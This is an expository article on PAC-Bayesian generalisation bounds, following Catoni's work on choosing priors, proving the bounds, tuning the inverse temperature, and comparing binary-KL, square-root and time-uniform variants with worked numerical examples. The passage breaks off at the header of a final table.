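# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds and the choice of prior, after Catoni

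## Risk, samples, priors and posteriors

A PAC-Bayesian bound puts an upper limit on how often a prediction rule, drawn at random from a distribution chosen using data, will err on new examples. The limit rises with how often such rules erred on that data and with the distance between the chosen distribution and one fixed before the data came in. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayesian" refers to the two distributions, called the posterior and the prior, though neither has to mean what it means in Bayesian statistics. The distance depends on the prior, which raises the question of which prior gives the lowest limit. Olivier Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, worked out an answer and ways of using it.

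### True risk and empirical risk

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses the example of a conservation project that wants a program to count the sea bass in pictures from a river camera, which photographs whatever swims past. Two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, represent each picture. A rule h (also called a hypothesis, classifier or predictor) is any function that takes such a description and returns a label, here "sea bass" or "not sea bass". A loss function scores the answer. In classification the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Other problems use other losses, such as the squared error when the rule predicts a number, but the simplest theorems require only that the loss stay between 0 and 1.

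We assume that the correctly labelled pictures are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. The true risk R(h) is the probability that h mislabels a new picture or, for a general loss, its expected loss. The empirical risk r(h), also called the training error, is the average loss of h on the n labelled pictures in the sample. We care about R, but we can compute only r, because the distribution is unknown.

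Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on the Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. The text is still English, but the accuracy can change dramatically, and theorems built on the assumption about independent draws do not cover this case. Catoni relaxes the assumption slightly by letting the n examples come from different distributions, as long as they are independent, and defines R as the average error probability over them.

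### Why a winning rule looks better than it is

Take a rule that someone wrote down before seeing the sample. Each picture in the sample is a draw from the same distribution as any future picture, so the expected loss on each is R(h), and so is the expectation of the average: E[r(h)] = R(h). The training error of a fixed rule is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it has no systematic lean. It also rarely strays far. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded independent quantities, implies that with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample,

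R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 examples, a training error of 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.248. Catoni gets 0.2402 from the same numbers with a sharper inequality.

In a formula like this, R(h) is fixed and r(h) varies, so, as Seldin points out, the formula means that the training error is unlikely to *underestimate* the true risk by more than the square-root term. Sterkenburg cautions that 1−δ describes the procedure before anyone draws a sample, and that concluding "this particular rule, with this low training error, probably has low true risk" takes a further argument, because that "probably" is about what it is reasonable to believe.

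The argument for fixed rules fails for a learned rule, because the learner chooses it after seeing the sample. Let ĥ be the rule with the smallest training error and h\* the rule with the smallest true risk. Then r(ĥ) ≤ r(h\*) on every sample. Taking expectations gives E[r(ĥ)] ≤ E[r(h\*)] = R(h\*), and R(h\*) ≤ E[R(ĥ)] because no rule has a smaller true risk than h\*. So on average, the training error of ĥ is less than or equal to its true risk.

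The gap can be large. Suppose 1,000 rules label pictures by tossing independent fair coins, and the sample has ten pictures. Any one rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten correctly, but the chance that at least one rule does so is about 62%. That rule would have a training error of zero and a true risk of one half. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after giving each candidate a single trial shot. If enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye.

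He also gives a version in which more data of the same kind doesn't help. There are 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The available rules are all possible tables from IDs to "even" or "odd". Given n students drawn at random, some table fits them all perfectly. But at least half the students are unseen, and on those the table does no better than chance, so its true risk is at least 1/4 however large n is.

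### Sharing out the chance of failure

The simplest solution is to require the bound to hold for every rule at once, so that it holds for the rule the learner chooses, however the learner found it. The union bound provides a way to do this: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

For a countable list of rules, choose weights π(h) ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and do it before seeing the sample. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each rule separately, but with failure probability π(h)δ in place of δ. The failure probabilities then add up to δ, and so with probability at least 1−δ, for all h simultaneously,

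R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ( ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget" and π as the way to divide it. The smaller a rule h's share, the larger its penalty ln(1/π(h)) and the looser its bound. With M equally weighted rules, each rule's penalty is ln M.

The margin between training error and bound grows slowly as a rule's weight shrinks, because it depends on the weight only through a logarithm. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 again, the margin is about 0.051 for a rule with weight one half and about 0.096, less than twice as much, for a rule with weight one in a million. But in the birthday problem 2²ⁿ tables share the weight equally, so each table's weight shrinks exponentially with n, and the margin is above 0.8 for every n. The bound is therefore consistent with the true risk of at least 1/4 but almost uninformative, as it should be for a learner that can memorise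 any sample.

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, calls this inequality perhaps the simplest example of a PAC-Bayesian theorem. It suggests learning by picking the rule that minimises the right-hand side, which trades off fit against weight. It also suggests giving more weight to rules that are likely to fit, based on domain knowledge.

### From single rules to distributions

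In *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, van Erven (2014) points out two weaknesses of the weighted union bound. The bound is loose when many rules have nearly the same losses, because it counts each one as a separate chance to go wrong. It also fails for continuous families. For example, if each rule is a line through the square of sizes and brightnesses, and π spreads its weight smoothly over lines, then every line has weight zero and the penalty is infinite.

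The PAC-Bayesian way out is to stop choosing a single rule. The learner instead chooses a distribution ρ over rules, and the bound concerns averages under ρ: the average true risk, written ρ(R), against the average empirical risk, ρ(r). Where ln(1/π(h)) stood, there is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of ρ from π:

KL(ρ,π) = Σ ρ(h) ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ),

with an integral over densities in place of the sum for continuous families. It is the expected log ratio of the two distributions under ρ. It is never negative, it is zero only when ρ and π are the same, and it is infinite if ρ puts weight somewhere that π puts none. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

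Two rules, A and B, are enough to see it work. Let the prior be even, π = (0.5, 0.5), and suppose that after seeing the data the learner moves to ρ = (0.9, 0.1). Then

KL(ρ,π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the posterior sits entirely on A, its KL divergence from the even prior is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, which equals the union-bound penalty ln(1/π(A)). In general, the KL divergence for a ρ that sits entirely on one rule h is ln(1/π(h)), and van Erven shows how the weighted union bound follows as a special case. The divergence depends heavily on the prior. For the posterior (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.368 nats with the even prior, zero with the prior (0.9, 0.1), and 1.76 nats with the prior (0.1, 0.9). Reversing the arguments also changes the value, and KL(π,ρ) with the even prior is 0.511 nats.

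Spreading the posterior ρ over several rules makes the bound less crude by reducing the KL divergence from the prior. Suppose the prior is uniform over 1,024 rules and 256 of them do equally well on the sample. If ρ picks one of these rules, the divergence is ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats. If ρ is spread evenly over all 256, it is ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats, with the same average training error. The bound therefore penalises the learner only for the distinctions it makes between rules. Van Erven's subtitle for this is "A Continuous Union Bound", although Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, reports that Catoni has argued there is more to PAC-Bayesian bounds than that.

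### What "prior" and "posterior" mean here

In Bayesian statistics, a prior usually expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data and rescaling. If the prior or the statistical model is badly wrong, the conclusions can be wrong too.

A PAC-Bayesian prior must not depend on the sample used in the bound. Suppose someone looks at the birthday sample, finds the table that fits it, and then chooses a "prior" with all its weight on that table. The penalty is then ln 1 = 0, and the formula bounds the table's true risk by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which tends to 0 as n grows. But the true risk is still at least 1/4. The formula fails because the budget argument requires fixing the shares before drawing the sample.

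There are no other restrictions on the prior π. Van Erven remarks that it "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs", and McAllester, in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013), calls it "learner bias" and assumes no relation between it and the distribution of the data. A poorly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. McAllester saw this as the main attraction. He cites experiments in which Bayesian methods tended to overfit when their assumptions failed, and offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior being true.

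The prior may also depend on the unknown distribution the data come from, and Catoni makes heavy use of this freedom. For instance, he considers a prior reweighted by exp(−βR), which favours rules with low true risk R. McLatchie (2025), in *Prior choice in PAC Bayes*, explains that this is allowed because R is the same whichever sample is drawn, so a prior built from R doesn't depend on the data. Such a prior can't be calculated without knowing the distribution, so any bound that uses it needs a further step before it yields a number.

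The posterior ρ can be any distribution over rules, and the learner can choose it after seeing the sample. It can be the Bayesian posterior, a Gaussian centred on the weights of a trained neural network, or a posterior that uses a loss in place of the likelihood, which Guedj (2019) groups under the name "generalised Bayes". Because the guarantee holds for every ρ simultaneously, the learner can try many posteriors on the same sample and keep the one with the best bound, provided the prior stays fixed.

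### Three predictors from one posterior

At least three methods turn a distribution over rules into a predictor, and the resulting predictors can have different error rates.

If rules A and B from the earlier example, with posterior weights 0.9 and 0.1, have true risks 0.1 and 0.5, the Gibbs classifier errs with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, because it draws a fresh rule from ρ for every new picture. This probability is ρ(R), the quantity that the standard bounds control.

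Alternatively, the user could draw a single rule and keep it. The expected risk before the draw is again 0.14, but the rule drawn has risk 0.5 one time in ten and risk 0.1 otherwise. A bound on the average risk gives only a weak guarantee for a single draw. By Markov's inequality, the chance of drawing a rule whose risk is at least five times the average is at most one in five. A stronger guarantee requires a bound made for single draws.

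The third option is to take a majority vote of the rules, weighted by the posterior. With two rules, the vote always follows A because A has more weight than B, so the majority vote has risk 0.1 and is not random. When the rules return numbers, one averages them instead, and Alquier calls the result the aggregated predictor.

The majority vote often errs less than the Gibbs classifier, but not always. If three equally weighted rules each err on a separate third of the pictures, the Gibbs classifier errs a third of the time and the vote never errs. If instead two of the three rules err together on 60% of the pictures and none errs on the rest, the Gibbs classifier errs 40% of the time and the vote errs 60% of the time. McAllester expected averaging to do better than random selection, but in 2003 he listed proving a better guarantee for averaging as an open problem.

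Catoni thinks that randomising to prove a theorem is usually a minor drawback. He argues that replacing a single learned rule with a posterior concentrated in a narrow neighbourhood around it will leave the labels mostly unchanged, except on a few doubtful examples where the original label was unreliable anyway.

### Where the bounds came from

The usual starting point is *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). According to Shawe-Taylor's later account in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, it bounded the error on new data through the volume of the largest sphere that fits among the rules consistent with the sample. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998), McAllester proved the weighted bound for countable lists, which is close to a result Andrew Barron had published in 1991. He also proved a bound for rules drawn at random from a chosen subset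 of the prior. His *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) covered arbitrary posteriors. Matthias Seeger tightened the theory in 2002, and Alquier notes that many later bounds follow from Seeger's. Catoni's work, from a 2003 preprint to the 2007 monograph, includes the first PAC-Bayesian "oracle" bounds, which compare the learned predictor with the best one available instead of with its own training error. Alquier, who wrote his doctoral thesis with Catoni, says that the community missed one of the main techniques in that work, localisation, and later rediscovered it under the name "mutual information bounds".

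## How a PAC-Bayesian bound is proved and what it trades off

A weighted union bound proof treats each rule separately and adds up their probabilities of failure. A PAC-Bayesian proof instead uses a single average over all the rules, weighted by the prior, to derive a bound that holds for every posterior at once. Catoni's version starts with one fixed rule and the 0–1 loss.

### The exponential moment of one rule

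Take a rule h and a positive number λ, and look at exp(−λ r(h)). Each error in the sample multiplies this quantity by exp(−λ/n), and each correct answer leaves it alone. One example therefore contributes a factor whose average is 1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n)). The examples are independent, so the averages multiply:

E[exp(−λ r(h))] = [1 − R(h)(1 − exp(−λ/n))]ⁿ.

Catoni rewrites the right-hand side with a function Φ. Put a = λ/n and define

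Φ(p) = −(1/a) ln(1 − p(1 − exp(−a))).

The right-hand side is then exp(−λ Φ(R(h))), and moving it across gives

E[ exp( λ[Φ(R(h)) − r(h)] ) ] = 1.

Φ is increasing and convex and maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so Φ(p) lies a little below p in between. For instance, when a = 0.427, Φ(0.274) = 0.234. As a shrinks to zero, Φ approaches the identity. The inverse of Φ is Φ⁻¹(q) = (1 − exp(−aq))/(1 − exp(−a)).

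If the examples come from different distributions, the expectation above is at most 1 instead of exactly 1, but the proof only requires the upper bound. The expectation is also at most 1 for losses between 0 and 1, because a lemma by Andreas Maurer shows that 0–1 losses with the same mean are the worst case.

Alquier teaches a simpler version that uses Hoeffding's inequality at this step, which gives R(h) − λ/(8n) in place of Catoni's Φ(R(h)). Catoni had earlier used Bernstein's inequality, also an approximation, and found that keeping the exact expression made the results simpler and tighter.

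### From one rule to every posterior

Write U(h) = λ[Φ(R(h)) − r(h)]. It is large when h looks much better on the sample than it really is. Now average exp(U(h)) over rules drawn from the prior, and call the result π(exp U). This is a random number, because it depends on the sample. Its expectation is

E[π(exp U)] = π(E[exp U]) ≤ 1.

The proof uses the independence of prior and sample when it swaps the two averages. If π is the same for every sample, its weights can come outside the expectation, and the average of exp U for each rule is at most 1. But weights that depend on the sample can concentrate on the rules whose U is large. In the example of 1,000 coin-tossing rules and ten pictures, with λ = 10 and the whole "prior" on whichever rule did best, exp U is about 44.6 when that rule has no errors. This happens 62% of the time, so the expectation is at least 27.

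The next step goes from the prior to an arbitrary posterior. For any bounded function g on the rules, let π′ be the prior reweighted by exp(g), so that π′(h) = π(h) exp(g(h)) / π(exp g). Then for every ρ with finite KL divergence from π,

ln π(exp g) = ρ(g) − KL(ρ,π) + KL(ρ,π′).

To check this, write ln(ρ/π′) as ln(ρ/π) − g + ln π(exp g) and average under ρ. The last divergence is never negative, and it vanishes when ρ = π′. Dropping it gives the change-of-measure inequality:

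ρ(g) ≤ KL(ρ,π) + ln π(exp g).

The quantity ln π(exp g) is the log-Laplace transform of g. By the lemma, it is the largest value that ρ(g) − KL(ρ,π) can take. Alquier traces the result to Solomon Kullback for finite sets of rules, and to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan for the general case.

Let the prior be even over the two rules A and B, and let g be 2 on A and 0 on B. The log-Laplace transform is ln(0.5 e² + 0.5) ≈ 1.434, which is the maximum over posteriors of the mean of g minus the KL divergence from the prior. A posterior equal to the prior gives 1 − 0 = 1, and one entirely on A gives 2 − 0.693 = 1.307. The posterior (0.9, 0.1) gives 1.8 − 0.368 = 1.432, nearly the maximum, because it is close to the reweighted prior π′ ≈ (0.88, 0.12), where the maximum is attained.

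Now put U in place of g. The inequality holds for all posteriors, and the only random term on the right that the learner cannot see, ln π(exp U), doesn't involve ρ at all. So it is enough to control that one number. Markov's inequality does this: a non-negative quantity with expectation at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1−δ, for every ρ simultaneously,

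λ[ρ(Φ(R)) − ρ(r)] ≤ KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ).

Because Φ is convex, Φ(ρ(R)) ≤ ρ(Φ(R)). Dividing by λ and applying Φ⁻¹ gives Theorem 1.2.6 of Catoni's 2007 monograph:

ρ(R) ≤ Φ⁻¹( ρ(r) + [KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ )

= ( 1 − exp( −λρ(r)/n − [KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ)]/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

Since 1 − exp(−x) ≤ x, there is also a looser linear form:

ρ(R) ≤ C · ( ρ(r) + [KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ ), with C = (λ/n) / (1 − exp(−λ/n)).

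The factor C is close to 1 when λ is much smaller than n, and it reaches 1.58 at λ = n.

Using Jensen's inequality in place of Markov's gives a bound on the expectation of ρ(R) over samples. It has the same form, but with ρ(r) and KL(ρ,π) replaced by their expectations and no ln(1/δ) term. With an average training error of 0.2, an average divergence of 10 nats and n = 1,000, Catoni gets a value below 0.2604. He warns against using such bounds to choose between predictors, since the order of two random quantities on a given sample can easily differ from the order of their averages. But the bounds are convenient for studying which prior would be best.

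### Fit against divergence

A learner who minimises the bound usually can't make both the empirical risk ρ(r) and the divergence KL(ρ,π) low, because concentrating the posterior on rules that fit the sample lowers the risk but raises the divergence. The inverse temperature λ sets their relative weight, with one nat of divergence counting as much as 1/λ of empirical risk.

For example, suppose n = 1,000, δ = 0.01, ρ(r) = 0.2 and KL(ρ,π) = 10. With λ = 427, the bound is 0.274, and one nat of divergence counts as much as about 2.3 errors on the sample. Another posterior might average 170 errors instead of 200 but have a divergence of 30 nats. Its 20 extra nats are equivalent to about 47 errors, more than the 30 it avoids, so its bound is worse, at 0.292. At a fixed λ, the posterior that minimises the bound is the Gibbs posterior, which is the prior reweighted by exp(−λr).

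For a fixed posterior, the bound is loose if λ is too small, because the divergence then gets a large weight, or too large, because Φ then moves further from the identity. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.357 at λ = 100, 0.277 at λ = 300, 0.279 at λ = 600 and 0.306 at λ = 1,000. It changes little in the middle of this range, so a rough guess at λ loosens it only slightly.

### Choosing λ without cheating

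Catoni gives a formula for a nearly optimal value,

λ = √( 2n[KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ)] / (ρ(r)(1 − ρ(r))) ),

which is where 427 comes from. Unfortunately the formula contains ρ(r) and KL(ρ,π), which the learner knows only after seeing the sample. The theorem doesn't allow this. U depends on λ, so each λ has its own set of unlucky samples with probability up to δ, and someone who picks λ afterwards can land in any of them. It is the same mistake as applying Hoeffding's inequality to the rule with the lowest training error.

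We can again list candidate values in advance and divide δ among them. Alquier describes a grid made of the powers of e between 1 and n, which John Langford and Rich Caruana used before Catoni. For n = 1,000 it has seven values, and equal shares add ln 7 ≈ 1.9 nats to the penalty. The bound in the example becomes 0.279, partly because e⁶ ≈ 403 happens to lie near the ideal value. A grid of all the integers from 1 to 1,000 can come closer to the ideal value but adds 6.9 nats, which gives a bound of 0.291. In general, the integer grid adds ln n to the penalty, while the powers of e add only about ln ln n.

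Catoni's own grid consists of all powers of some α > 1, with share 1/((k+1)(k+2)) for αᵏ. These shares sum to 1, so the grid can be infinite. With α = 2, the best entry is 512, which adds 4.7 nats and gives a bound of 0.286. He then extends the bound to every λ above 1, which is possible because some grid value always lies within a factor α below λ.

### Two bounds with no λ

Another way out is to compare ρ(r) with ρ(R) through a function that has no free parameter. The binary KL divergence is the KL divergence between two coins, with chances q and p of heads:

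kl(q,p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The proof runs as before with n·kl(r(h),R(h)) in the place of U(h). This time the expected exponential isn't 1, but Maurer showed in 2004 that it is at most 2√n. The result is Matthias Seeger's bound, which he developed together with Langford, with Maurer's improved constant: with probability at least 1−δ, for all ρ,

kl(ρ(r),ρ(R)) ≤ [KL(ρ,π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

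To bound ρ(R) from above, one numerically finds the largest p for which kl(ρ(r),p) satisfies the inequality. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) calls this the upper inverse of kl.

McAllester's bound is looser but easier to read. Pinsker's inequality says that kl(q,p) ≥ 2(q−p)², and putting this into the previous bound gives

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + √( [KL(ρ,π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n) ).

McAllester's original 1999 bound had larger constants. Its numerator contained ln(1/δ) + (5/2)ln n + 8 instead of ln(2√n/δ), and its denominator was 2n − 1.

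The following values are for n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a divergence of 10 nats.

| Bound | ρ(r) = 0.2 | ρ(r) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Catoni, with the best λ fixed in advance | 0.274 | 0.014 |
| Seeger–Maurer, binary KL | 0.284 | 0.019 |
| Square-root form, current constants | 0.297 | 0.097 |
| Square-root form, McAllester's 1999 constants | 0.341 | 0.141 |

The whole gap between the first two rows comes from the term ln(2√n), which is 4.1 nats here. Without it, the binary KL bound would also give 0.274. Pascal Germain and colleagues proved in 2009 that Catoni's bound, minimised over λ, equals the binary KL bound with that term removed. Catoni's bound is therefore tighter in the table only because λ was chosen well before seeing the data. Of the grids above, the seven-value one keeps half of this advantage and the other two lose it.

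The square-root form is looser for a different reason. Error counts fluctuate most when the risk is 1/2, and Pinsker's inequality uses the variance at 1/2 for every risk. The variance of one loss is 0.25 at a risk of 1/2 but only 0.16 at a risk of 0.2, and binary KL reflects this difference. The difference matters much more near zero: when a learner fits its training data perfectly, so that ρ(r) = 0, the first two bounds are preferable because they shrink in proportion to 1/n, while the square-root form shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

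There are compromises. Niklas Thiemann and colleagues derived one in 2017 from the inequality kl(q,p) ≥ (q−p)²/(2p), which holds for q < p. For any c between 0 and 2,

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r)/(1 − c/2) + [KL(ρ,π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (nc(1 − c/2)).

Here the learner may choose c after seeing the data, because the formula follows from the binary KL bound by algebra alone. It gives 0.307 in the first column and 0.038 in the second. The formula is useful because it is easy to minimise by computer over c and ρ together. Similarly, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses the binary KL bound to derive a stronger version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once, with an extra term that depends only on n.

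### Drawing one rule and keeping it

All of these bounds concern ρ(R), the risk of the Gibbs classifier. For someone who draws a single rule ĥ and keeps it, Catoni's Theorem 1.2.7 says that with probability at least 1−δ, over the sample and the draw together,

R(ĥ) ≤ Φ⁻¹( r(ĥ) + [ln(ρ(ĥ)/π(ĥ)) + ln(1/δ)]/λ ).

This proof is shorter than the previous one and doesn't need the change-of-measure lemma. Like the previous one, it starts from E[π(exp U)] ≤ 1. It then rewrites the average under π as an average under ρ with weights π/ρ, and applies Markov's inequality jointly to the sample and the draw from ρ.

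The log ratio for the rule actually drawn now replaces the KL divergence. With the even prior on A and B and the posterior (0.9, 0.1), the log ratio is ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59 nats if A is drawn and −1.61 nats if B is drawn. It is negative for B because the posterior picks B less often than the prior would. The average under ρ is 0.368, the KL divergence from before.

This is far stronger than applying Markov's inequality to ρ(R), but it doesn't hold uniformly over posteriors. The learner has to choose a method for turning samples into posteriors in advance, and can't compare several on the same sample and keep the best without a further union bound. Catoni points out that for the Gibbs posterior the two theorems give the same numerical bound, one on the average risk and the other on the risk of the rule drawn. Single-draw bounds are also useful for majority votes.

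### Is there a better comparison?

Φ, binary KL and the plain difference all fit into one general theorem, also due to Germain and colleagues. Take any convex function D of two risks. Then with probability at least 1−δ, for all ρ,

D(ρ(r),ρ(R)) ≤ [KL(ρ,π) + ln(I/δ)]/n,

where I is the largest expected value of exp(n·D(r(h),R(h))) over all possible true risks, for 0–1 losses. A cleverer D might give a tighter bound, and Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, worked out how much there is to gain.

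They first allowed D to depend on the sample, which does not give a valid bound but shows the limit of the method. For any given sample and posterior, no D gives a lower value than Catoni's bound at its best λ, which equals the binary KL bound without its ln(2√n) term. They confirmed this numerically by representing D as a small neural network, constrained to be convex, and training it to minimise the bound. The values approached Catoni's but did not fall below it.

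A valid bound must use the same D for all samples, and its expected value still can't be lower than that of the binary KL expression without its extra term. But Catoni's bound with one fixed λ may not come close to this lower limit. In one test, with n = 30 and δ = 0.1, half of the samples gave a training error of 30% with a divergence of 1 nat, and the other half gave 40% with 50 nats. No single λ works well for both halves. The ordinary binary KL bound, which includes the extra term, was lower on average than Catoni's at any λ, and the bound with a learned D was lower still. In another test, where the two cases were similar (2% with 1 nat and 5% with 2 nats), Catoni's bound with one fixed λ came close to the lower limit.

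Nobody has proved that the floor is itself a valid bound. Langford asked in 2002 whether the extra term could be removed, and Foong and colleagues left the question open. In practice, their result is mostly useful for deciding when to stop looking for a better D. If a valid bound is already close to the floor, any large improvement has to come from something other than D. In the worked example, changing D could lower the bound by at most 0.010. Reducing the divergence, which depends on the prior, from 10 nats to zero would lower Catoni's bound from 0.274 to 0.240.

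Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, explained why binary KL performs best. The best comparison is the Cramér function of the losses, which describes how quickly the probability that an average lies far from its mean falls as the number of draws grows. For coin tosses that function is binary KL, and for Gaussian variables it is a multiple of the squared difference. They also found that the ln(2√n) term can be replaced by one that depends on ρ(r) and KL(ρ,π). In the worked example the new term would be 6.0 nats, more than the 4.1 it replaces, but it would be only 1.2 nats if the training error were zero. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether a constant would suffice in all cases.

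### Small samples

The usual alternative to a PAC-Bayesian bound is to hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and count errors on the part held back. This is hard to improve on when data is plentiful, but with only 30 examples, each one held back is a significant loss to training. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches on samples of 30 and 60 points, in artificial tasks that involved classifying points on a line.

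To compare the PAC-Bayesian and test-set bounds at their best, they used 80,000 practice tasks to train a separate learning method for each bound, including the prior and, for some bounds, the form of the comparison. They then averaged each bound over 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1. Catoni's bound and the learned comparison gave almost the same results. When 40% of the sample was used to shape the prior, both were slightly tighter than any test-set bound based on the Chernoff method. But the exact binomial test-set bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest.

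Suppose a rule makes one error on 18 test examples. With δ = 0.1, the binomial test-set bound on its risk is about 0.20, and the Chernoff bound, which uses exponential moments, is about 0.24. PAC-Bayesian proofs also use exponential moments, so even when the posterior equals the prior and the KL divergence is zero, the general theorem can at best match the Chernoff value. Matching the binomial bound would need a different method of proof.

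A learner with a tighter guarantee can still predict worse. At the 40% split, the true risk of the test-set learner was about double that of the PAC-Bayesian learner, which had used all the data. With 30 data points, the binomial bound is the better choice for a certificate, but it may not be for good predictions. The tasks were one-dimensional, with Gaussian priors and posteriors, so the exact ranking may not carry over to realistic data.

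### Stopping when the bound looks good

So far the user has chosen n in advance. In practice people often add data, recompute, and stop when the result is good enough. Then n depends on the data, so an ordinary bound no longer holds with the stated probability.

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, changed the last step of the proof so that the bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. Examples arrive one by one, with λ/n held constant. Each new example multiplies exp U(h) by a factor whose average is at most 1, so the expected next value of π(exp U) is never higher than the present one. This makes π(exp U) a supermartingale. Ville's inequality (1939) gives a probability of at most δ that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 will *ever* reach 1/δ. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment only,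 so replacing it with Ville's extends the result to all moments without loosening the bound.

For the simpler Hoeffding version of Catoni's bound, the result is that with probability at least 1−δ, for every number of examples t and every ρ,

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λ/(8n) + [KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ)]/(λt/n),

where r is now the empirical risk on the first t examples, and n is just a number the user picks in advance. At t = n this is the ordinary bound. Elsewhere it is valid but not ideally tuned. Suppose the divergence stays at 10 nats and the user sets λ = 342, the best value for n = 1,000. The margin over the training error is 0.085 at 1,000 examples and 0.053 at 4,000, where a bound tuned for 4,000 would have given 0.043. However long the data collection continues, the margin never falls below 0.043.

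The binary KL bound is harder to extend because it applies a convex function to the two risks, so the supermartingale argument no longer works. Chugg and colleagues instead use a related process that runs backwards in time. This gives either a bound that holds for all sample sizes but is looser by a constant factor and a term of order ln ln t, or one that holds for all sample sizes from a chosen n onwards and is as tight as the original.

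### Unbounded losses and dependent data

The proof uses the bounded loss in only one place, the exponential moment of a single rule. If losses can be arbitrarily large, as squared errors can, that moment may be infinite. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) works with a bound in which the penalty is

[KL(ρ,π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]/λ,

where Ψ stands for whatever the exponential moment turns out to be. In the Hoeffding version for losses between 0 and 1, Ψ is at most λ²/(8n). For unbounded losses the user has to limit Ψ through an assumption about the unknown distribution, and the guarantee is then only as good as the assumption. Hellström and Guedj do this by assuming that the exponential moments of the losses are no larger than those of a known family, such as Poisson or gamma distributions. That rules out heavy-tailed losses, where extreme values are too common for the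 exponential moments to be finite.

The averages for the n examples multiply because the examples are independent. When each example depends on the one before, the sample contains less information than n independent examples would. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) gives bounds that divide the KL term by an extra factor, the pseudo-spectral gap γ, which measures how quickly the chain's dependence on its past fades. For a finite set of rules, the margin shrinks roughly as 1/√(γn), so reaching the same margin takes about ten times as many observations with γ = 0.1 as with γ = 1. A user who doesn't know γ has to estimate it or assume a value.

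The supermartingale bounds of Chugg and colleagues need no such factor even for dependent data, but they bound the average of the expected losses at each step, given everything before it, rather than the risk on a fresh example. The two quantities are equal for independent draws from one distribution but can differ greatly when the process drifts, so a low average over the data already seen does not guarantee a low risk on later data.

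## The posterior that minimises the bound

At a fixed prior and a fixed λ, a learner can lower the linear bound only through the sum ρ(r) + KL(ρ,π)/λ. Write Z for π[exp(−λr)] and G for the Gibbs posterior. With g = −λr, the identity behind the change-of-measure inequality rearranges to

ρ(r) + KL(ρ,π)/λ = −(1/λ) ln Z + KL(ρ,G)/λ.

Only the last term depends on ρ, and it is zero only at ρ = G, so G is the only minimiser and the minimum is −(1/λ) ln Z. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, G also minimises Catoni's sharper bound at the same λ.

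The last term is also the amount by which the sum rises when a learner uses a posterior other than G. Sampling from G is often hard, so a learner may use a Gaussian instead. If that Gaussian has a divergence of 5 nats from G and λ = 427, the sum rises by 5/427 ≈ 0.012.

### Two predictors

*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with 500 training examples and two rules. One rule makes no training errors and the other is wrong half the time. The prior puts probability 1/2 on each rule, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 100.

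Here Z = 0.5 + 0.5e⁻⁵⁰, which is almost one half, so the minimum is (ln 2)/100 ≈ 0.007. The Hoeffding version of the bound adds ln(1/δ)/λ ≈ 0.030 and λ/(8n) = 0.025, giving a guarantee of 0.062. Moving from the prior to the posterior lowers the average training error from 0.25 to almost zero, with a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

Now suppose the prior puts all its weight on one rule with a training error of 0.1. The prior's average training error is lower than before, but the posterior must also put all its weight on that rule, and the guarantee is 0.155. The amount of prior weight on good rules therefore matters more than the prior's average training error.

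The table shows what happens in the two-rule example at other values of λ, each fixed in advance.

| λ | Weight of G on the bad rule | Minimum of ρ(r) + KL(ρ,π)/λ | Hoeffding version | Catoni's Φ version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
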